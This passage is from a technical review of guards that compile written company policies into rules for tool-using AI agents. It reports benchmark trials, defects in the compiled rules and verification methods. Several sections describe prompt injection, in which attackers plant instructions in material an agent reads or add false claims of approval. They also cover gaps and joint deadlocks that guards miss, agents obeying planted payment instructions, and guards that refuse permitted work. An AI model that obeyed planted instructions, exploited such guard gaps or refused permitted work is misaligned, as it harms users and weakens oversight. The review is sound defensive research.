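It also rejects rules that cover every tool when it can't narrow them to fewer tools. One rejected rule was about eligibility for compensation. When Yu and colleagues switched this check off, that rule was applied to flight bookings and profile lookups, neither of which its clause mentions.

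Finally, two rules for the same tool can require incompatible states. If one rule allows a tool only for pending orders and another allows it only for delivered orders, the tool will never run. When the guard loads a rule file with this conflict, it removes both rules. This prevents a permanent block but leaves the tool without either check, so someone should read the report and decide which rule was right.

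### How often the defects occur

| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Rule blocks the tools that clear it | 0 | 4 |
| Confirmation rule covers read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Predicate reads an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can clear the predicate | 5 | 0 |
| Rule covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| All structural defects | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |
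| Invented tool name | 0 | 0 |
| Too few votes | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicates merged | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

Only 10 of the 79 candidates became rules, but more than half were removed only because they repeated others. The defect percentages also include repeats. Five airline candidates attached the same insurance clause to the same wrong tool, and the counts in several other rows are close to multiples of five. The 29 defective airline candidates may therefore represent only six or seven different mistakes, and the defect rate for another company's policy could be very different.

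The candidates named only real tools and used listed predicates, but the model combined them in ways that could not work. A reviewer would probably find these errors harder to spot than an invented name.

Yu and colleagues also had a stronger, unnamed frontier model extract rules from the airline policy, and it made some of the same mistakes. Of its 91 candidate rules, 6 read an argument that their tool lacks, and 5 of these attached the insurance clause to the tool for changing baggage. The model also produced an authentication rule for all 14 airline tools that would have refused every call. The compiler missed this rule, and the paper doesn't explain why. The guard repeats most of the checks when it loads a rule file, and it removed the rule at that point.

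These defects affect about 8% of the frontier model's candidates, compared with 37% of Gemma's, so better models may well need fewer repairs. But a single rule like the authentication one would still make the guard unusable.

### What happens without the checks

To measure the effect of each check, Yu and colleagues ran a new extraction, froze its candidate rules (69 for the airline and 46 for the shop), and compiled them repeatedly with different checks switched off. They counted a rule as inoperable if it blocks the only tools that clear it, if no tool can clear it, or if it reads an argument its tool lacks.

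| Checks | Airline rules | Inoperable | Retail rules | Inoperable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Without the self-blocking check | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Without the argument check | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Without the check that some tool can clear the predicate | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| All off | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. Turning off only one check at a time left far fewer broken rules, probably because a rule that passes one check often fails another.

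The zeros in the top row are weaker evidence than they look. Yu and colleagues call their grader independent because it examines the finished rules and ignores which checks fired. But its three definitions of "inoperable" closely match three of the checks, so a compiler with those checks switched on was very unlikely to fail. The bottom row is more informative, although it comes from one extraction per policy and only 19 rules.

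The grader looks for inoperable rules, not wrong ones, so it would pass a rule that worked perfectly but enforced the opposite of the policy.

### A working rule that forbids the wrong thing

A telecom company's policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule that passed every structural check but blocks payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

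This looks like an inversion that the prepared list should have prevented. The list stops the model from confusing a prohibition with a precondition, but the model can still select "a bill is overdue" when the clause needs "no bill is overdue". Yu and colleagues don't say whether this rule dates from before the list. If it came after, inversions became rarer but did not disappear.

A program can detect the faulty rule by replaying it over recorded conversations of an agent without a guard. For each pair of rule and tool, the program calculates what share of the calls in runs the benchmark scored as successful the rule would have refused. A sensible prohibition should rarely block such calls.

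The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). It also guarded `resume_line`, which restores a suspended phone line, and would have refused none of the 44 calls to it. Deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful restriction, so the test flags individual pairs of rule and tool.

Yu and colleagues flag a pair if it refuses at least 90% of its calls in successful runs, a threshold they set with the telecom case in mind. None of the 40 pairs in the airline and retail rule sets reached it. The highest rate was 5 refusals in 6 calls, for confirmation before a booking. Many refusals occurred because the guard requires a new confirmation for each change, while the recorded agent often made several changes after one "yes". One pair had no calls in successful runs, so the test gave no result for it.

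The replay test has therefore caught one error, on a policy that the researchers used for development, and nobody has measured how many errors it misses. It missed the basic-economy rule, which refused permitted cabin upgrades at least four times in the replay, because its refusal rate stayed below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more such errors but also flag many valid confirmation rules.

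The test can't detect a rule that is too weak, because such a rule refuses very little. Yu and colleagues list three examples among the 11 rules they compiled for three of AgentDojo's settings:

- A clause on calendar events requires the user to have requested the event's title and participants, but the rule checks only whether the user requested some change.
- A clause on deleting emails concerns whether the assistant sent the email itself, but the rule again checks only for a request to change something.
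- A clause on forwarding private content concerns the recipient, but the rule looks for unfamiliar links in the message. A different rule does check the recipient.

All three rules are structurally valid because their tools and predicates exist and are compatible. To notice the problem, someone has to compare each rule with its clause and know what the predicate tests.

### Deadlocks between rules, and the tables behind the checks

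The deadlock check examines one rule at a time, so it misses deadlocks between rules. Suppose one rule blocks `get_order_details` until the agent has read the customer's profile, and another blocks `get_user_details` until the agent has looked up an order. Neither rule blocks the tool that clears its own predicate, so both pass, but neither tool can ever run because each must wait for the other. Yu and colleagues used their own predicates to build a two-rule file with this kind of fault, and the guard loaded it without an error.

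A program could check for joint deadlocks without a solver, although the compiler does not include this check. The program would start a list with the tools that no rule blocks, add any tools that these can unblock, and repeat until nothing changes. Any tool still missing from the list could never run.

The checks also rely on hand-written tables. For each predicate on the list, someone has to write the code that evaluates it and record which tools clear it and which arguments it reads. If the authentication entry listed only the email lookup, the compiler would still block the lookup by name and zip code, and a customer who couldn't remember their email address couldn't authenticate. Someone also has to update the tables whenever a company adds or renames a tool.

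### VeriGuard proves that code meets a contract

Some systems go further and prove mathematically that a rule is correct. The proof requires a formal statement of what "correct" means, which a language model usually writes.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start from a safety request in ordinary language and a description of the agent. A language model writes a policy function in Python, which returns "allow" or "deny", together with a contract for the function. The contract has preconditions, which must hold before the function runs, and postconditions, which must hold when it finishes. In the standard notation, the claim to prove is:

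{preconditions} function {postconditions}

For the basic-economy clause, the function and contract might look like this in simplified form:

```
precondition:    cabin is one of the airline's cabin classes

function:        if cabin is basic_economy, deny
                 otherwise, allow

postconditions:  if cabin is basic_economy, the answer is "deny"
                 otherwise, the answer is "allow"
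```

The model also writes ordinary tests and corrects the function until it passes them. A program called Nagini then tries to prove the claim for every input that satisfies the precondition, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody thought of. If the proof fails, Nagini returns an error or a counterexample, and the model revises its work.

The proof for this example would succeed, even though both the function and the contract leave out the cabin changes that the airline permits. Nagini can't detect the omission because it isn't given the airline's policy. This kind of error is likely because a language model writes both the function and the contract from the same request, so the same misinterpretation can easily end up in both.

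Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a person confirming that the constraints match what the user meant. A model lists ambiguities in the request, and the user resolves them. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible interpretation, and the proof then depends on an interpretation that nobody has approved.

The proof also assumes that the language model fills in the function's arguments correctly at run time. If the model records a basic-economy ticket as "economy", the verified function will allow the change, as its contract requires.

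On the web tasks from GuardAgent's evaluation, VeriGuard caught 99–100% of the violations, but about 5–9% of its refusals were of permitted tasks, depending on the model. If the functions had passed verification, these errors must have come from the contracts or the arguments. But some functions may not have passed, because the system stops trying after a set number of attempts, and Miculicich and colleagues don't report how many did.

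It is also unclear how much the proofs contribute to security. Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time and tested each version on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents. They reported that the share of successful attacks reached zero before they added formal verification. A simpler guard, in which a language model judges each action directly, also reduced the share to zero, but the agent completed fewer tasks on average. The proofs may still prevent faults that these attacks don't trigger.

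### interwhen proves that a checker matches a specification

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. A frontier model (Claude Opus 4.7 in the experiments) reads a policy document and writes a formal specification of the policy's rules, programs called verifiers that check an agent's work against those rules, and proofs that the verifiers match the specification.

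Each proof must show that the verifier rejects everything the formal rule forbids and accepts everything it allows. A verifier that refused every action would therefore fail, even though it would satisfy a contract that only listed cases to deny.

People then have to check only the specification against the policy, not the verifier's code. This could save a lot of work for a complicated rule, such as a baggage allowance that depends on cabin class and membership level. It saves very little for the basic-economy rule, because its specification is about as long as the code. In both cases, if the specification omits an exception and the reviewer doesn't notice, the verifier will provably follow an incorrect specification.

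Bhat and colleagues tested the verifiers on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, with Qwen3-30B as the agent. The agent scored 32.17% without verifiers, 83.77% with automatically generated Lean verifiers, and 87.70% with Python verifiers that people had checked.

Most of that improvement came from sources other than the policy document. Python verifiers based on the policy alone raised the score by only about 10 points, to 42.11%. Adding rules that the researchers worked out from recorded runs raised it to 71.10%, and having another model also predict which tool calls each request needed raised it to 87.70%.

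One added rule concerned mobile data. The policy allows the agent to add at most 2 GB, but the tasks required exactly 2 GB. A verifier proved correct against the written policy would accept 1 GB, and the agent would fail the task. A proof can't show whether the company wants exactly 2 GB and wrote its policy badly, or the benchmark's expected answers are stricter than the policy.

Bhat and colleagues also prove a theorem about when feedback from imperfect verifiers helps an agent. In their model, an agent that is following the policy slips with probability δ at each step, and an agent that has broken it recovers with probability γ. Over a long run, the agent complies with the policy for this share of the time:

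γ / (γ + δ)

If the probabilities of slipping and recovering are both 10%, the compliant share is 50%. If feedback raises the recovery probability to 40% without causing more slips, the share rises to 80%. False alarms can cancel this benefit if they cause a compliant agent to make mistakes. The theorem is about the effect of feedback, so it provides no evidence that any particular rule matches its clause.

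### Solvers that check one call or a whole rule set

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses an SMT solver while the agent is running. According to Yu and colleagues, a language model helps people translate a tool-use policy into logical constraints, and the solver checks each proposed tool call against them.

Going by that description, the solver establishes only that one call satisfies the constraints, given the facts it receives. This can stop a forbidden call, but it doesn't show that the constraints make sense together. If two of them contradict each other for some tool, every call to that tool will fail, and the operator may find out only when the agent gets stuck. People do help translate the text into constraints, though, a step that proofs don't check.

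Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, run the solver before deployment and check all the rules together. They describe each situation with a limited set of values, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The solver then searches for a situation in which the rules lead to a decision that breaks a security requirement:

a possible situation + a decision that follows from the rules + a broken requirement

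If no such combination exists, the rules satisfy the requirement in every situation the model can represent. This check can find faulty interactions that checking each rule separately would miss, but only if they violate a written requirement. A joint deadlock could pass, because a guard that blocks every action satisfies any requirement that only forbids actions. Zhang and colleagues also generate their rules from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and failed runs instead of a policy document, so their proofs don't show whether a rule matches a clause.

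### The step from text to specification

Lean, Nagini and SMT solvers all compare one formal statement with another. Someone therefore has to interpret a policy sentence as a formal statement before a proof can begin, and the proof doesn't check that interpretation. A second proof couldn't check it either, because it would need a specification of its own.

Other methods can still provide evidence that the interpretation is right. For example, two people could independently write specifications from the same clause, and a solver could search for a case where the specifications disagree. For the basic-economy clause, the solver might find the case of the passenger who wants a better seat on the same flight, and the airline could then decide what its policy means. This method would not catch a mistake that both people made.

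Habib and colleagues checked access-control rules by translating them back into English, which takes less work than a proof. Their checks missed some errors, but most of these were dropped conditions, which a proof against the same faulty rule would also miss.

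## Trials of compiled rules on tool-using agents

Rules that pass every static check can still block actions the policy allows, or fail to block violations of clauses they don't cover. These errors appear when an agent works through realistic tasks with the guard on. Most of these trials use one of two benchmarks.

τ²-bench uses the same kind of customer-service conversations as τ-bench and also scores runs mainly on the final state of the database. It has 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks. In some of them the agent should make a change, and in others it should refuse a request that the policy forbids.

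AgentDojo tests agents in four settings: banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. Attackers plant instructions in the material that the agent reads, and the benchmark measures how often the attacks succeed and how often the agent finishes the user's task.

### Fewer violations and fewer changes

Yu and colleagues tested the rules from their NOMOS compiler on τ²-bench, with one 26-billion-parameter model playing both agent and customer. The guard enforced ten airline rules and five retail rules. They ran each airline task five times and each retail task four times, with and without the guard, and counted violations among the calls that change data, such as cancelling a booking.

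| | Airline, no guard | Airline, guard | Retail, no guard | Retail, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Attempts the guard refused | – | 226 | – | 208 |
| Task success, average run | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks that succeeded in every run | 20.0% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.8% |
| Safe completion | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

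The violation rate fell by a factor of about 26 for the airline and 4.5 for the shop. Missing confirmations were the main problem, with the confirmation rule accounting for 61% of refusals for the airline and 84% for the shop.

The guard seems to have removed violations without much reducing compliant changes, at least on the checker's strict reading of the confirmation clause. The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the guard on, but the number that complied with the checker's rules fell only from 119 (353 changes minus 234 violations) to 113. In retail, compliant changes rose from 423 to 542.

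The rise in airline task success is weaker evidence that the agent did useful work. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones the agent should refuse, so an agent that refused every request could score up to 48%. In one of the paper's experiments, a guard with no access to the conversation prevented success on every task that required a change, but the agent still succeeded in 99% of its runs on the refusal tasks. This gives an overall score of about 47.5%, almost exactly that of the guarded agent in the table.

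Yu and colleagues don't break down success by type of task, so it is unclear how many of their successes involved a completed change. With a second agent, Llama-3.3-70B, airline success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, but the agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs, so at least 89 of its 117 successful runs changed nothing. Refusing forbidden requests is useful to an airline, but an agent that almost never changes a booking is of little use to its customers.

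Safe completion is the share of runs that pass the benchmark without violating the checker's rules. With the guard, it rose in retail even though ordinary task success fell slightly. Of the 239 successful retail runs without the guard, 52 contained a violation, compared with 11 of 229 with it.

Yu and colleagues also tested the same guard with two other rule sets. The average success rate on airline tasks was 42.8% with 16 hand-written rules and 46.4% with 14 rules extracted by a frontier model, compared with 47.6% with the small model's ten rules. The hand-written rules showed no advantage, though a test with 50 tasks could easily miss a moderate difference.

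### An audit of the checker

All these violation rates depend on the checker, a set of 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand. They kept the checker separate from the compiled rules because a guard scored against its own rules would look nearly perfect. The HIPAA trial by Datla and colleagues had this weakness.

The audit of the checker used 160 calls from the recorded runs, with 30 that the checker had flagged and 50 that it had passed in each domain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each call after reading the conversation up to that point. It agreed with the checker on 50.0% of the calls when it had the full policy (κ = −0.01) and on 51.6% when it had only the clauses that the checker covers (κ = 0.02). Neither level of agreement is better than chance.

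Such low agreement would normally cast doubt on at least one of the two. Yu and colleagues reviewed the 77 disagreements on the covered clauses and settled the factual ones by recomputing the facts from the tool results.

| Cause of the disagreement | Number |
|---|---|
| The judge got a fact wrong | 30 |
| Whether one "yes" covers several changes | 24 |
| Whether the agent had listed the details before asking | 19 |
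| The checker missed a real violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

The judge sometimes made crude factual errors, such as ruling that bookings made 23 hours earlier were too old for the 24-hour cancellation window. The checker doesn't test whether the agent listed the details, because there is no simple way to compute that.

All three misses were in the sample of 50 retail calls. In one, the agent sent a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card. In the other two, it exchanged an item for the same item. Yu and colleagues added two rules to the checker and recalculated, which raised the retail violation rate from 27.7% to 30.8% without the guard and from 3.3% to 6.9% with it. The recalculation found 21 more violations in the guarded runs, more than doubling the count. The sample of 50 airline calls contained no misses, but a sample that small could easily leave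 out a rare one.

The audit supports the checker on facts such as dates and payment methods. It cannot settle the 43 disagreements about interpretation, and it leaves out clauses that the checker doesn't cover. When given the full policy, the judge flagged another 14 calls under such clauses, for instance because the agent had not recalculated a price. Some of those objections may be mistaken too, but the true violation rates are probably somewhat higher than the published ones.

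### One "yes" or several

The checker requires a new "yes" for every change, even if the agent announced several together. A more lenient reading would let one "yes" cover all the announced changes.

| | One "yes" per change | One "yes" per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Airline violations | 66.3% → 2.6% | 36.8% → 2.6% |
| Retail violations | 30.8% → 6.9% | 13.6% → 5.3% |
| Airline safe completion | 32.4% → 47.6% | 35.6% → 47.6% |
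| Retail safe completion | 41.0% → 47.8% | 47.1% → 47.8% |

The guard also enforces the strict reading, so part of the measured improvement comes from two programs using the same interpretation of a debatable question. Under the lenient reading, violations still fall by a factor of 14 for the airline and 2.6 for the shop, but the shop's gain in safe completion almost disappears.

The lenient reading also changes the earlier comparison of compliant changes. If one "yes" is enough for a batch, the unguarded airline agent made about 223 compliant changes (63.2% of 353) and the guarded agent made 113, roughly half as many. An airline that wants the lenient reading would therefore need a different confirmation rule, and only the airline can decide which reading it intends.

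In one recorded conversation, the strict rule stopped the agent from completing a booking that the customer had confirmed. The agent's first call failed because of a formatting error, and the guard blocked the retry because the failed attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent apologised and transferred the customer to a human colleague. Yu and colleagues defend the refusal because a retry can differ from what the customer approved. This is a fair concern, but a guard could instead compare the retry with the approved details and ask for confirmation again only if something important had changed.

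### What the rules let through and what they wrongly refused

The three remaining airline violations all concern baggage charges. The 40 in retail have more varied causes:

- 21 fall under the two clauses that the audit added to the checker, on refund destinations and same-item exchanges. The compiler had never written rules for them.
- 14 are missing confirmations. Nine of these are calls to the tool that changes a customer's address, which the confirmation rule doesn't cover, and four follow from such calls. The guard let the last one through even though its own rules refuse the call on replay.
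- 5 break a requirement to look up the order first, which also has no rule.

Apart from the one unexplained call, these are gaps in the rule set that an engineer could close by adding rules or extending a binding. No such list exists for the clauses that neither the guard nor the checker covers.

False refusals are harder to count. Yu and colleagues replayed the basic-economy rule, whose binding also blocks permitted cabin changes, over recorded runs that had succeeded without a guard. The rule refused 15 calls, all attempts to change only the cabin. The researchers count four of these as false refusals, because the judge objected to the other 11 on different grounds, such as how the agent had presented the price. But the basic-economy clause permits cabin changes, so the rule misapplied it all 15 times. Fourteen of the calls came from a single task, and successful runs contain few forbidden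 calls, so these counts don't give the rule's overall error rate.

The hand-written rules contain the same mistake, so comparing the compiled rules against them doesn't reveal it. They agreed with all 228 refusals that the compiled airline rules made in the replay, and the checker counts ten cabin-only changes as violations. Without those ten, the unguarded violation rate would be 63.5% instead of 66.3%. The effect is small here, but perfect agreement with a hand-written reference doesn't rule out false refusals.

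### Planted instructions and the cost of blocking them

AgentDojo has no policy documents, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page security policy for each of its four settings and compiled these policies into rules. Most of the rules require the user to have named the target of an action, such as the recipient of a payment. The table gives the results for the 26-billion-parameter agent.

| Setting | Successful attacks, no guard → guard | Ordinary tasks completed, no guard → guard |
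|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Workplace chat | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The guard stopped nearly every attack, but in workplace chat it also reduced the completion of legitimate tasks by 76 percentage points. Users there often ask the agent to act on something it has to find first, such as an article a colleague posted that they want summarised and sent to the team. Because the user hasn't given the web address, the rule treats it like one that an attacker planted. In banking, the rule interferes much less because users mostly pay people they name or have paid before.

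In an earlier compilation of the chat policy, a mismatched argument name left a rule inactive on several tools. With that defect, the agent completed 57.1% of ordinary tasks and 14.3% of attacks succeeded. After the repair, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 14.3% of ordinary tasks. The repair activated the rule as intended, but the rule was poorly suited to the agent's work.

The zeros also overstate the protection slightly. In 8 of 288 banking trials, the agent responded to planted instructions by sending money to someone already in the account's payment history. The rule allows such payments, and AgentDojo doesn't count them as successful attacks because the money didn't reach the attacker's account.

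The trials are decent evidence that a guard can enforce a short, purpose-written policy, but weak evidence that a compiler can extract one from a real handbook. Yu and colleagues knew the attacks when they wrote the policies, and they concede that several clauses outside banking name the things these attacks target. They also revised the banking policy because its first version required a separate confirmation, which AgentDojo's single-instruction tasks can't supply. They used only attack-free runs for the revision, but it still makes the 8-point loss in banking look better than a first attempt would have.

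Operators who can accept some risk can use defences that interfere less with legitimate work. Repeating the user's request to the agent after each tool result lowered the success rate of banking attacks only to 31.9%, but did not reduce the share of legitimate tasks completed. Yu and colleagues also ran Progent, in which a language model writes the rules from the user's request instead of a policy document. It let 5.6% of attacks through and completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks. Most of its failures involved requests such as paying a bill "like last month", which don't identify the recipient.

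### ToolGuard and FORGE

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolGuard, which gives each tool its own checking function in Python. As Yu and colleagues describe it, a language model writes the function from the policy and also produces examples of compliant and violating calls. The system turns these examples into tests and rewrites the function until it passes them. The result is then scored on 61 separate hand-written tests. Because a model writes both the function and the first set of tests, both can contain the same misreading of the policy, as can also happen in VeriGuard.

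Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard and their own guard, PolicyGuard, with three agents on the τ²-bench airline tasks. A task counts as a success only if the agent succeeds in all four runs.

| Agent | Guard | Refusal tasks (24) | Change tasks (26) | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 18 | 5 | 46% |
| | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 | 52% |
| | PolicyGuard | 24 | 5 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 | 72% |
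| | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 | 58% |
| | PolicyGuard | 24 | 15 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 | 48% |
| | ToolGuard | 19 | 3 | 44% |
| | PolicyGuard | 24 | 6 | 60% |

ToolGuard made all three agents better at refusing but interfered with legitimate changes. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 8 of the 13 change tasks it had completed without it. On the change tasks, ToolGuard blocked about three quarters of the agents' proposed changes. Some of those blocks were justified, since an agent can skip a required step on the way to a permitted change, but the newly failed tasks suggest that many were not. The agents also tended to retry blindly, because ToolGuard's fixed error messages gave little guidance on what to do next.

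These results come from a competitor, and the test may not fully represent ToolGuard. The PolicyGuard paper describes ToolGuard's functions as having no access to the conversation, but *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a later paper by the same team, states that ToolGuard can use conversation history. If it can, and the tested version did not, the table understates what ToolGuard can do. But the team generated ToolGuard's functions with GPT-5.4 and used a human-curated mapping from policy clauses to tools, which should have helped.

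Palumbo and colleagues describe FORGE, which they first called PCAS, in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). FORGE records the whole run as a graph of messages, tool calls and tool results, with links between events that may depend on one another. When the agent proposes an action, a Datalog engine applies the rules to the graph. The action goes ahead only if the engine derives "allow" and does not derive "deny". Otherwise the agent receives structured feedback. Datalog always reaches an answer, so the check can't run forever.

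Yu and colleagues report that FORGE raised the number of successful trials from 52 to 88 out of 90 on six selected airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. The improvement is large but hard to generalise from, because six selected tasks can't represent the 164 in those two domains. A language model translated the policy into Datalog, but people reviewed the translation before use, so the result applies to corrected rules.

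FORGE's rules can refer to the text of a message, but Datalog cannot interpret it. Kang and colleagues report that the published airline policy searches messages for words from hand-picked lists. The policy might therefore miss a customer's agreement if it contains none of the listed words.

### A guard that reads the conversation

Kang and colleagues built PolicyGuard for such cases. Whenever the agent proposes a change, a language model reads the conversation so far, the full policy and the compiled checklist for that tool. It marks each item as met or not met, then allows the call or blocks it with a short message about the missing step, such as offering travel insurance. In the main test, the guard used the same model as the agent.

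With PolicyGuard, all three agents handled all 24 refusal tasks correctly in all four runs. On change tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini did not improve, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained two tasks, which could be due to chance. In retail and telecom, the researchers tested only GPT-5.4, and its overall improvement in each domain was equivalent to one extra task out of 114. PolicyGuard improved refusals without the drop in helpfulness that ToolGuard caused.

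A separate reviewer helped more than having the agent review its own work. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own proposed changes using the same policy and checklist, its success rate on airline tasks rose from 46% to 50%. With PolicyGuard as the separate reviewer, it reached 58%.

The extracted checklist was a poor replacement for the policy. When Kang and colleagues removed the policy text and made every checklist item binding, GPT-5.4's average success on change tasks fell from 44% to 29%, and the share of proposed changes that the guard blocked rose from 44% to 60%. Errors they found when auditing the checklist help explain this. Five of its 48 items were stricter than the policy, and one number was wrong, with gold members in business class allowed three free bags instead of four. With the policy in the prompt, the model could often recognise that an item didn't apply.

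Some false refusals remained. With Gemini, the guard rejected the answer "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because it wasn't the literal word "yes". In another task, the guard required a formal insurance offer after the customer had already declined insurance. Without a guard, Gemini had succeeded at both tasks in all four runs. With PolicyGuard, it succeeded in one run of the first task and two runs of the second.

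The guard also let two invalid calls through on the refusal tasks because it relied on the agent's claims, in one case that a gift card held enough money and in the other that a certain flight existed. The booking system rejected both calls, so they did no harm, but a guard that took its facts from tool results would not have relied on either claim.

PolicyGuard added 13 to 45 seconds per airline task, depending on the model, and about one or two US cents in model fees. The delay would probably matter more than the fees. A smaller GPT-5.4-mini guard removed nearly all the delay but kept only half of the 12-point gain.

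### Rules that supply a missing action

Most compiled rules can only block actions, but some policy clauses require the agent to take additional ones. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026, *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*) built a guard for an in-car assistant that identifies which required actions are missing.

One clause in the car's policy requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. A language model compiles this into a rule with a trigger, a source of facts, a condition and a remedy:

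```
trigger:    set_air_conditioning
read:       get_vehicle_window_positions
condition:  position > 20
remedy:     open_close_window(that window, 0)
```

Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's 100%, and the rear windows 0% and 10%. The agent drafts a call that only turns on the air conditioning. Before the call runs, the guard estimates the state the car would be in afterward, finds two windows open beyond the limit, and returns two ready-made calls that would close them. The agent adds these to its draft, and the guard checks again. Because the guard simulates the draft's effects, it also catches a draft that opens a window too far in the same step.

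Twenty-five further checks cover problems such as made-up identifiers, missing confirmations, and claims of actions the agent never took. A language model can confirm or discard the uncertain findings, but it doesn't review the definite ones and can't overrule them.

Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system in a competition on CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. On 30 hidden tasks with three attempts each, it succeeded in all three attempts on 16 tasks (53.3%), against 15 (50.0%) for the organisers' baseline. The difference in average success rate was larger, at 66.7% against 60.0%. The system did best on tasks that test whether the agent makes up facts or abilities, and worst on those where the agent had to decide whether a request was ambiguous enough to need a question. It used more than four times as many tokens as the baseline and took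 19 seconds per turn instead of 3.

Bouchekir and colleagues did not test the system without the compiled rules, so the competition result can't show how much the rules contributed. The researchers attribute the uneven results partly to tasks that no compiled rule covers.

### Fixed code or a language model

The case for reading the dialogue starts from the fact that the same tool call can be right in one conversation and wrong in another. Kang and colleagues give this a mathematical form. Let p be the probability that a call complies with the policy, given the call and everything that came before it. A guard that sees only the call has to give one estimate for all the conversations in which that call occurs. Measured by squared error, its unavoidable extra error is:

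the average, over calls, of the variance of p among conversations with the same call

If customers confirmed a certain booking call in half of the conversations, p is 1 in those conversations and 0 in the rest. The best single estimate is then 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. A guard with the full history could reduce that error to zero.

Kang and colleagues count 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements as beyond a guard that sees only a call's arguments. This is a good argument against such guards, but it doesn't show that a guard needs a language model to read the rest. The NOMOS guard keeps facts from tool results and the customer's messages, and FORGE keeps a graph of events. By Kang and colleagues' labels, 10 of the 29 need only the result of an earlier lookup, such as the cabin on a reservation. Ordinary code can handle those 10 and the 14 that depend on the arguments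 alone. A language model has an advantage on the other 19, which depend at least partly on what the customer and the agent said.

Fixed code is fast and consistent, and it can also ignore an agent's unsupported claims. In the banking trials, the NOMOS guard refused every call that targeted the attacker's account or used the attacker's password, including in attacks that included false claims of the account holder's approval. When Kang and colleagues added false claims of approval to the airline refusal tasks, PolicyGuard's score dropped modestly, from 100% to between 88% and 96%. The audit of the NOMOS checker also suggests that language models are unreliable with dates and amounts, which code easily gets right.

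However, a mistake in fixed code repeats every time the same case comes up. The basic-economy rule will refuse every cabin upgrade until somebody narrows it, whereas a model given the policy may infer that the clause doesn't apply. But a consistent error is easier to find and correct than an intermittent one.

PolicyGuard clearly outperformed ToolGuard on the airline tasks, but a comparison between its approach and the NOMOS guard was inconclusive. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a guard in the style of PolicyGuard, which averaged 47.2% success on the airline tasks, against 47.6% for the NOMOS guard. The rebuilt guard succeeded in all five runs on 38% of tasks, compared with 32% for NOMOS, a difference that could be due to chance. Its runs took 74% longer on average. When a small local model did the reading, the share of tasks with five successes fell to 16%. Because the PolicyGuard-style guard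 was a reconstruction and there were only 50 tasks, the comparison could have missed a modest advantage for either guard.

Both kinds of guard can also miss early mistakes, because they usually act only when the agent proposes a tool call. In telecom support, the agent often has to guide a customer through a fixed sequence of steps on the customer's own phone, and it can go wrong long before it calls a tool that changes anything. PolicyGuard raised the share of telecom tasks that succeeded in all four runs only from 19% to 20%. PolicyGuide, the later system from Kang and colleagues, reached 61%. It compiles the policy into a flowchart and has a model work out the next required step whenever the customer speaks. In the airline domain, where the order of steps matters much less, PolicyGuide scored 62% and PolicyGuard 58%.

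One compromise is to have code check cabins, dates and payment methods, and to use a language model only for conditions such as whether the customer understood and agreed. The in-car guard already divides checks roughly this way, but its trial covered only 30 tasks and did not compare the guard's parts, so it can't show whether the division helps.

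## How much of a policy document reaches the rule set

A guard can't enforce a clause that is missing from its rule set, and a trial reveals the gap only if one of its tasks involves that clause. Two missing retail clauses accounted for 21 of the 40 violations that got past the NOMOS guard. The pipeline of Datla and colleagues missed between 24% and 45% of the passages that annotators marked, depending on the document.

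Two studies from 2026 can be compared more closely because both started from the same policy for an AI assistant that handles medical records. People wrote the rules by hand in one study, while a language model generated them in the other. The researchers in the second study claim much wider coverage, but their published rules don't support that claim.

### Eighty-eight clauses, 23 of them coded by hand

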